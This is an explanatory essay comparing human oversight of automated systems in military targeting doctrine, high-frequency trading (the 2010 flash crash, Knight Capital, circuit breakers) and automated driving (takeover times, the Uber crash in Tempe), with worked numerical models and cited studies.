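In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

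They also warn commanders against relying too much on software without human oversight and state that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area, whichever tools they use.

Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's software does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with the doctrine because the official was describing present practice, while the new chapter describes a possible future. But a person who monitors actions that software has started is on the loop, rather than in it, so the assurance would no longer hold for critical decisions handled that way. The statement does not define which decisions are critical.

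The change would matter most when reviewers fall behind, because a staff shortage would no longer limit the number of strikes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers, on duty at all hours, take half an hour over each. They finish 480 and leave 520. If each strike needs approval, those 520 targets wait and some military opportunities may be lost. If software starts each strike unless a person objects, those 520 strikes go ahead unreviewed.

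### Where the forecast came from

The idea that war will become too fast for people is older than Maven. Thomas Adams, a retired American army officer, set it out in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, a 2001 article in the army journal *Parameters*. His argument was about volume as well as speed. He expected weapons too fast, small and numerous for people to direct, and more data than anyone could make sense of without machines.

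Some writers in the Chinese military later described a "battlefield singularity", the point at which people can no longer think fast enough to keep up with combat. The American analyst Elsa Kania brought the phrase to Western readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She reported what particular strategists expected, which is weaker evidence of China's plans than an order or a budget would be.

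Also in 2017, the retired marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain named the idea "hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. In an essay for *Force India*, Husain and Allen define it by the speed that comes from automating decisions and the large number of actions machines can carry out at once. People would give broad instructions, and machines would plan, carry out and adapt the mission, making thousands of decisions with no further input. Kasapoğlu (2025), in *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens*, reports that Husain and Allen expected the gap between winners and losers to resemble the one between the American army and Saddam Hussein's Iraqi army.

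The forecast rests on an argument with three steps:

1. The side that decides and acts faster wins.
2. People are the slowest step in deciding and acting.
3. Rivals must therefore remove people, or lose to someone who does.

### Speed and accuracy

The first premise still has supporters. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) expects differences in the ability to make decisions, and to make them quickly, to be decisive. She also wants the military to measure the quality of decisions, which matters because deciding faster can also mean making mistakes sooner.

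A simple model shows when speed pays. Let n be the number of strikes a day, q the share that hit the right kind of target, and w the damage that one wrong strike does to the attacker's own cause, measured in successful strikes. The daily gain is:

V = n(q − w(1 − q))

Suppose a careful force makes 100 strikes a day and 95 per cent are right, while a hasty one makes 1,000 and 85 per cent are right. The careful force gains 95 − 5w and the hasty one 850 − 150w. If a wrong strike only wastes a missile on a decoy, w is about 1, and the hasty force is far ahead. The two are equal when w is about 5.2. If w is 10, the careful force still gains 45 and the hasty one loses 650. A strike on a school can cost an attacker allies and public support, so w may be very high. (The model counts only the effect on the war. The law protects civilians whatever the military gain.)

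If both forces have only 100 missiles a day, the hasty one gets 85 right and 15 wrong, and it does worse at any positive value of w.

The war with Iran offers evidence for both sides. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iranian missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and drone attacks by 83 per cent within the first ten days or so. This suggests a rapid opening campaign worked, although nobody has separated the effect of fast targeting from that of the many aircraft and missiles involved. But ten weeks after the war began, Iran could still attack three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* identifies the scale and pace of the strikes as what was new in the campaign, but they did not end Iran's resistance in the first weeks.

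### Where the time goes

Even if speed wins wars, removing people helps only to the extent that people cause the delay. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time spent on the step being improved, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. American planners prepare each day's flights on a 72-hour cycle. Suppose people spend 12 of those hours choosing and approving targets, so p is one sixth. Making that step 100 times faster would cut the cycle to about 60 hours, a speed-up of 1.2. Making it instantaneous would save only seven more minutes.

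Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, think software could also speed up the rest of the cycle and the resupply of ammunition to artillery units. They think the main obstacle is access to data, much of which is in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units. So part of the delay comes from files being in the wrong place, as the analyst's note on Minab was, rather than from slow human thought.

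Other delays are physical. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometres an hour takes 68 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on the target instead of 86 seconds, the whole process takes about 78 minutes instead of 70. Troops and fuel move even more slowly, and governments may take weeks to decide whether to fight or to accept a ceasefire.

Resolving uncertainty also takes time. If the only picture of a site is seven years old, somebody has to get a new one, whether a person or a program makes the decision. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that artificial intelligence makes people more important in war because of this uncertainty. Machines predict well when data are plentiful and goals are clear, but war often provides neither, so people have to judge what to value and which data to trust.

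Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that command means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence, while machine learning generalises from past examples, and that no amount of data or computing power will close that gap. That last claim looks less secure now. According to CSIS, a former Maven official has described language models helping analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. How well the models do this is a separate question, but the limit Hunter and Bowen describe may not be permanent.

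### Whether rivals have to remove people

Besides the first two premises, the conclusion requires that a side cannot become fast enough while keeping people involved, and that the time a machine saves outweighs the harm from its extra errors. Armies can often avoid choosing between speed and human control by adding reviewers, preparing lists earlier or letting software collect the evidence while people judge it.

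Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, expects competition to override such options. He describes people moving from in the loop to on the loop and finally off it, because each country will assume that its competitors are building whatever it declines to build. The danger is real even if that assumption is false. One side may gain an advantage if it alone removes people, but if both do, neither gains speed over the other, and both take on the machines' errors and the risk of an escalation that neither intended. But Zweibelson calls his article a thought piece and looks as much as a century ahead, so his forecast is a poor reason to remove people from today's targeting cells.

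The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of how far rivals under pressure will automate. Both armies have had strong incentives to automate for years, and they have let computers steer drones through the last few hundred metres, but people still choose most of the targets. Kasapoğlu, who thinks the trend favours hyperwar, concedes that drone warfare has produced a new class of highly effective operators rather than autonomous killer robots.

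### Engagements that speed decides

Defenders of the forecast can answer that some targets leave before a slow process can finish. Suppose a mobile launcher fires a missile and its crew needs ten minutes to pack up and drive away. Detecting the launch takes one minute, and a bomb from an aircraft overhead takes three minutes to aim and fall. That leaves six minutes for everything else. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff once had to move targeting information by hand between eight or nine systems. That work could easily use up the six minutes. If the crew then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher is 10 kilometres away after fifteen minutes.

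Speed decides this engagement, but that need not mean removing the person. If software finds the launcher, matches it with the aircraft and displays both in one minute, a reviewer can take four minutes to look for houses nearby and still finish in time. Human review becomes too slow only when the time available falls to seconds, as with a missile in its last mile before a ship.

Such engagements can also decide wars. A navy that lost its carriers on the first day because their guns could not fire until someone approved might never recover. This is a strong argument for automatic defence against incoming missiles, but it does not extend to lists of buildings, where taking another hour to review a target usually does no harm because the building will still be there.

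## Automated trading, the 2010 flash crash and trading halts

Trading programs on stock exchanges already respond to one another at the speed forecast for machines in a hyperwar. People set the programs' goals and limits, and the programs trade in thousandths of a second. But an exchange's operator can stop all of them at once, and no one can do that to the machines of armies at war.

An exchange keeps a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, called the order book. A sale uses up the highest offer to buy first, then the next highest, so a large sale pushes the price down further when few buyers are waiting. Traders call a market liquid when it has plenty of waiting offers. Many of these offers come from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Most of these firms have no duty to keep making offers when prices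 fall.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract, an agreement to trade later at a price fixed now, and its price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. It puts much of the blame on how the firm carried out the sale. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly the contracts sold. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken more than five hours over a sale of this size.

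Volume was a poor guide because it also rises when programs trade among themselves. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 per cent rule, 27,000 contracts of such trading would trigger the sale of about 2,400 more, although no new buyer had appeared.

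Meanwhile, as buyers withdrew, waiting offers to buy the E-mini fell to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the price dropped by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011) explains that the safeguard acts when stop-loss orders would carry the price outside a permitted range. Many investors leave these orders to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades go through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the firm's program went on selling until about 2:51.

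Few people could have worked out what was happening in five seconds, so the first new buy orders after the pause probably came from programs, or from people who had already decided to buy at a low price.

The pause applied only to the E-mini, and trading in individual shares got worse after it. Many firms' trading programs had shut themselves down because prices had moved further than the firms thought plausible, and people then had to decide whether to restart them. So few offers were left that some sales went through at placeholder prices that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40, sold for one cent. By 3 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels.

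That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. Someone who had sold at 55 per cent below that price had to accept the loss.

### The dispute over the cause

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the official findings that there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). Others have looked for a single culprit. CME Group, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, argued that its market kept absorbing orders while the share markets failed, a conclusion in which it had an obvious interest. IFM observes that E-mini volume surged to eight times that of a fund holding the same shares, which most traders took as a sign that futures were driving share prices, though volume alone cannot show which market led the other.

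In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel so that others would think many people wanted to sell. The CFTC claimed in its complaint that his orders "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, but this does not establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined detailed trading data in *The Flash Crash* (2016) and considered it "highly unlikely" that he did. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that the three researchers largely supported the regulators, blaming a large, badly executed sale in a market already in poor condition.

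A paper by Menkveld and Yueshen, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers a possible reason why the sale did so much damage. Arbitrage traders buy in whichever market is cheaper and sell in the more expensive one, so a seller in one market normally reaches buyers in all of them. If the arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call this evidence suggestive.

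High-frequency traders' programs followed much the same pattern that afternoon as on the previous three days, but because buyers were scarce, it made the fall in prices worse. A firm that tested its program alone, or in an ordinary market, could have found nothing wrong with it.

### Crashes shorter than a second and a half

The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to watch it, but price jumps in single shares that end before anyone could react are far more common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) counted 18,520 such jumps between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day, in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*. *Scientific Reports* published a revised version of the paper in 2013.

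Johnson and colleagues counted a crash when a share price fell at least ten times in a row without rising and lost more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds. A spike was an equivalent rise. They then tested whether the sizes of these events followed a power law, a pattern common in price movements over longer periods, in which large events are rarer than small ones by a regular proportion. The pattern fitted events lasting more than a second, but no longer fitted when the researchers included shorter ones, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, so they concluded that below these durations machines trade without people.

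They explained the change with a model in which N traders choose among strategies based on the last m price movements. The model has 2^(m+1) different strategies. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders use the same one and their orders tend to cancel out. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small, and many traders use each strategy and buy or sell together. The typical size of price movements is then proportional to N instead of √N. With 1,000 traders, their formula gives a typical movement of 30 units when m = 12 (8,192 strategies) and at least 144 units when m = 3 (16 strategies).

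The main weakness is that the price data do not identify who traded. Johnson and colleagues inferred from the timing that machines were responsible, and acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require data on traders' identities. A single order sent by a person could also pass their test. Suppose buyers are bidding for 100 shares at every cent from $20.00 downwards, and somebody sells 1,800 at once. The order runs through 18 prices, and the share price falls by 17 cents, or 0.85 per cent, in a few milliseconds.

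*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) blames mini flash crashes on intermarket sweep orders, together with market rules. American exchanges normally may not fill an order at a worse price than another exchange is offering. With an intermarket sweep order, the trader takes on responsibility for meeting that rule and can sell through one exchange's order book immediately. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not the lower bids behind it.

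*Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) tested how often a single trade accounts for most of the price movement. A crash caused this way needs no chain of programs reacting to one another. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, report an earlier result that 60 per cent of the events in 2007 and 2008 were each triggered by a single large order. In their own data on 100 heavily traded shares, they found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the latter were in American Airlines shares on a single day of frantic buying. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events, and the largest jumps came with little trading. Both findings suggest a shortage of waiting offers. If so, an order from a person could trigger an event as easily as one from a program.

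This evidence weakens the claim that most of these events are algorithms competing with each other, but a person still cannot intervene in an event that lasts 25 milliseconds.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

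Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July, staff installed new software on its eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the function. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

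When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. The server had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for each one long after it was complete. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 shares, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. Getting rid of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for each second the fault lasted.

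Knight's staff could have acted much sooner. From 8:01 a.m., its systems had sent them 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts. Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened. They had no written procedure for when to disconnect the router, so technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran the old function too.

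Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which was enough time to react, but they were trying to understand the fault when they only needed to stop the machine. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring brokers to check orders automatically before sending them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, so the power to reverse trades did little to help Knight after its mistake.

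### Controls that work at different speeds

The fastest control is a broker's automated check of each order before sending it. The program can reject an order that is too large, repeats another or would take the firm past its capital limit. The slowest control is a halt to the whole market. The table lists the American rules, whose price bands and market-wide thresholds date from 2013, and two designs that slow trading down.

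| Control | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's check | An order that breaks a preset limit | The order is never sent |
| Speed bump at the exchange IEX | Every incoming order | A delay of 350 millionths of a second |
| Periodic auction | A clock | All trades happen together, for example every tenth of a second |
| Price band for one share | The best price stays at the band's edge for 15 seconds | A five-minute pause |
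| Market-wide halt, first two levels | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent before 3:25 p.m. | A 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide halt, third level | The S&P 500 falls 20 per cent | Trading ends for the day |

For most large companies' shares, the price band extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $40, no trade can take place below $38, so a one-cent sale like Accenture's is impossible. The bands are wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares and, in many cases, during the last 25 minutes of the day.

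The thresholds for market-wide trading halts are lower than they were in 2010. The old rules used the Dow Jones index, and after 2:30 p.m. they required a fall of 20 per cent. The Dow fell by about 9 per cent in the flash crash, so there was no market-wide halt. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8 per cent from the previous day's close, which would now cause a 15-minute halt.

Speed bumps and auctions are meant to limit the advantage of speed in the race between machines. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim found that price gaps between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. They proposed frequent auctions, in which arriving first within an interval brings no advantage. If auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, a trader who is one millisecond faster benefits only from news that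 arrives in the last millisecond of each interval, which is 1 per cent of the time. Neither design gives people time to intervene. The delay from IEX's speed bump is about a six-hundredth of the time a person needs to press a button.

### Whether halts calm markets or hasten selling

A halt gives buyers time to notice low prices and firms time to find faults and raise money. But investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it stops them trading, pushing the price towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues derive it mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares cut their holdings as a halt approaches because they won't be able to adjust them during it. This makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

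In January 2016, China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies fell by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Both halts were triggered on the first day. On the fourth day, the fall reached 7 per cent within a couple of minutes of the market reopening after the first halt. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and anyone still holding shares at the second had to keep them overnight, so investors had good reason to sell quickly.

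American experience with trading halts is more favourable. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days, triggering a 15-minute halt each time. None of the falls reached the next threshold, 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and other firms later found no significant magnet effect, though the exchanges were judging a system they ran themselves. Nobody can tell how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

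Pausing some shares while others keep trading can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused almost 1,300 pauses. Dealers normally value a fund by the shares it holds, but many of those shares were paused or had not yet opened, so dealers could not tell what some funds were worth. Several funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Overall, the evidence favours short halts with widely spaced thresholds. There is weaker evidence that halts reduce how far prices eventually fall.

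### A "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier at the think tank CNAS, applied the lesson of the flash crash to autonomous weapons in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He argues that if both sides in a conflict deploy such weapons, an accident could make the fighting spiral out of control before people can stop it, which he calls a "flash war". Regulators limit flash crashes with circuit breakers, he observes, but battlefields have none.

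Escalation of this kind can happen without a malfunction. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at 1.2706 times. Each round of changes multiplied the prices by about 1.27, and the book reached $23.7 million. A price starting at $100 would take about 52 rounds to get that high. Either rule would have been harmless if the rival's price had been fixed.

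Suppose two groups of uncrewed boats each answer an attack with 20 per cent more fire than they received. After ten answers, or half a minute at three seconds each, the fire is about six times as heavy. If each side instead answered with 20 per cent less, the fire would fall to about a tenth of its original level after ten answers. Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on the rules, and the faster the exchange, the less time anyone has to change them. Neither navy could test beforehand how the two sets of rules would interact, because each keeps its own secret.

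*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes a similar result in a wargame, where the speed of the players' autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. A wargame depends on its designers' assumptions, so it is better at showing how this could happen than how likely it is.

### Where markets and war differ

Exchanges can stop all trading in a share because every trader depends on them to trade. Two opposing armies have no shared operator that can stop both sides' machines. Each army can halt its own, but a side that stops alone may lose its machines. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, but military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

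A military clash may also lack the forces that end a market crash. A share at half its usual price attracts buyers, but a government whose fleet has been damaged may conclude that a war has begun and that it should strike while it still can. The regulators also had nearly five months and records of every trade to reconstruct the flash crash, while a government under attack would have to judge within hours, from its own records alone, whether the attack was deliberate.

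In some ways, though, war is safer than the comparison suggests. A trading order crosses a city in well under a millisecond, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Weapons also run out, and most cannot be used until somebody moves them within range. A flash war is therefore most plausible where armed machines are already close together, such as on rival patrols in a narrow strait, or in computer networks, where attacks travel as fast as trades. The first clash could be over in seconds, but people would usually still have to make the decisions that turned it into a large war, and they might decide badly if they believed the clash was deliberate.

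### Substitutes for a circuit breaker

The fastest controls in markets are the limits a broker places on its own orders, which do not depend on the stock exchange. A military could put similar limits on its own weapons. For example, a boat might need new permission after firing back twice, or lose its permission to fire outside a set area or after ten minutes. In the example above, if each side could fire back only twice, the firing would end after 12 seconds. The boat would then be exposed if the attack were real and continued. The limit must also block the weapon automatically, since Knight had a limit that did not block its orders.

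Rivals could also agree on limits. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre suggest an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and the two navies met every year to discuss violations. Horowitz and Scharre also consider keeping autonomous weapons out of certain areas.

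A rule that keeps boats out of an area is fairly easy to check, because outsiders can see whether a boat has entered it. Limits inside software are much harder to verify, and an army could remove them in minutes. Governments might keep them anyway, because a limit that prevents an accidental war also benefits the side that follows it.

A hotline is too slow to interrupt the clash itself. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, but sending a message still takes minutes, and deciding whether to believe it takes longer. After the first exchange of fire, a government can use the hotline to explain that its machines fired by mistake and offer to pull them back. The offer will be more convincing if the machines have already stopped.

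## Automated cars and the handover to the driver

A car at motorway speed takes several seconds to stop, and a person or machine has to steer it in the meantime, whereas a broker can disconnect a faulty trading program at once. Carmakers divide the driving between person and machine in two opposite ways. Automatic emergency braking steps in when a human driver reacts too slowly, while conditional automation drives the car itself and requires the person to take over when it reaches its limits.

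Engineers grade these systems by level. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, called conditional automation, the driver may watch a film but must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car can drive without a human driver, but only in certain places or conditions.

### Emergency braking: the machine steps in

A car with automatic emergency braking divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision. When that time becomes short, the car warns the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car brakes, even if the driver has not understood or noticed the danger. It waits before braking because the driver may already be dealing with the hazard, and needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

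In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars that only gave a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often, and cars that also braked did so 50 per cent less often. Many warned drivers apparently still responded too late. In a 2022 study of systems that brake for pedestrians, she found 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night.

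In May 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted a rule that would require automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles by September 2029. The systems would have to brake for both vehicles and pedestrians and warn the driver of a collision, according to an amendment from that November, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024). David Harkey, the president of IIHS, welcomed the rule because it covers pedestrians in the dark, but called the long wait unnecessary (Carrier Management, 2024). The wait may grow longer, because lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure by April 2026 whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

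### How long drivers take to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the first sign of danger, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

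The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because drivers take longer when they are given more time. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while those who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. When people have time, they check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over. The figure of 2.7 seconds therefore partly reflects how urgent the situations in the experiments were.

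Practice and the type of alert also affect how quickly drivers take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time, so experiments that repeat the task underestimate how long people would need the first time they had to take over in their own car. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a light alone. Age made no consistent difference.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which each circumstance multiplies the takeover time. For an urgent request, made by sound to someone looking at a fixed screen, it gives:

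T = 2.15 × 1.26ʰ × 1.20ʳ

Here T is the mean takeover time in seconds, h is 1 if the driver is holding a device, and r is 1 if the driver must take other road users into account. Otherwise, h and r are 0. When both are 1, T is 3.25 seconds.

Almost all of these drivers sat in simulators, and more recent evidence suggests that this matters. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles that appeared in the journal *Human Factors* in 2026, cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, in which drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take control. But drivers in such reports are mostly trained testers watching for trouble, so an owner who is reading a message is unlikely to react as quickly.

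The table converts these times into distance at 30 metres a second, which is 108 kilometres an hour.

| Interval | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button at an expected flash | 0.21 seconds | 6 metres |
| Average takeover in the manufacturers' reports | 1.14 seconds | 34 metres |
| Mean takeover in the 129 studies | 2.72 seconds | 82 metres |
| Urgent takeover with a device in hand and traffic around | 3.25 seconds | 98 metres |
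| Warning time that many experiments give | 7 seconds | 210 metres |

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second when its sensors detect a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or 64 metres, to stop. If it brakes automatically after 0.3 seconds, it stops 77 metres short of the lorry. If it hands over to a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to brake, it stops 4 metres short. If the driver takes 3.25 seconds, the car hits the lorry at about 46 kilometres an hour.

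### From the first touch to good control

A driver can touch the wheel without knowing what is happening on the road. Moving the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex, and the time it takes hardly varies with the situation. Liang and colleagues therefore count a takeover as starting with the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10 per cent. But this input marks only the start of manual driving, and the driver may have braked before checking whether another car was close behind.

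In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had little time or were under mental strain took over quickly but braked or steered hazardously. Drivers also take far longer to steady the car than to start steering it. In a simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

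Researchers who test different warning times recommend warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead. Liang and colleagues report that the recommended time is, on average, 6 seconds longer than drivers need to take over. They propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer of this kind. With the average takeover time they give, 2.65 seconds, the car would have to warn the driver 260 metres before the problem.

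They also warn that a driver who is asked too early to take over may see no reason for the request and mistake it for a false alarm. It is unclear how early is too early. In one study they cite, older drivers preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15.

### Distraction, sleepiness and long watches

Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels 40 metres in that time. Looking at a screen without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay comes from putting the device down and moving the arms, so Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent.

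Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no significant effect on takeover time. However, a driver deep in conversation may take the wheel as quickly as other drivers but understand less of the traffic around them.

There is less evidence on sleepiness. Keeping the eyes closed before the request added 1.19 seconds, but the figure comes from five or fewer studies, and a volunteer with closed eyes is not necessarily asleep. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong urge to sleep that slows the senses and movements, from fatigue, which can come from hard mental work or long, monotonous watching, so a driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Most experiments did not record drowsiness, and experiments that left out drivers who never responded made the average look better than it was.

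Even rested people struggle to stay alert through long, quiet watches, as the Patriot crews did. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured how soon attention declines. His participants watched a pointer move round a dial in small, regular jumps for two hours and had to report occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. The driver of a level 2 car has a similar task.

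### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, with one employee, the operator, behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

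| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
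| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The system detected Herzberg early but could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

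Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the system was supposed to check the danger while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and the delay used up almost all of that distance. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres from its speed at the time. If it had braked as the delay began, it would probably still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but much more slowly. An alert at that point would have come too late, because the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to respond,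 less than half the mean takeover time in the simulator studies.

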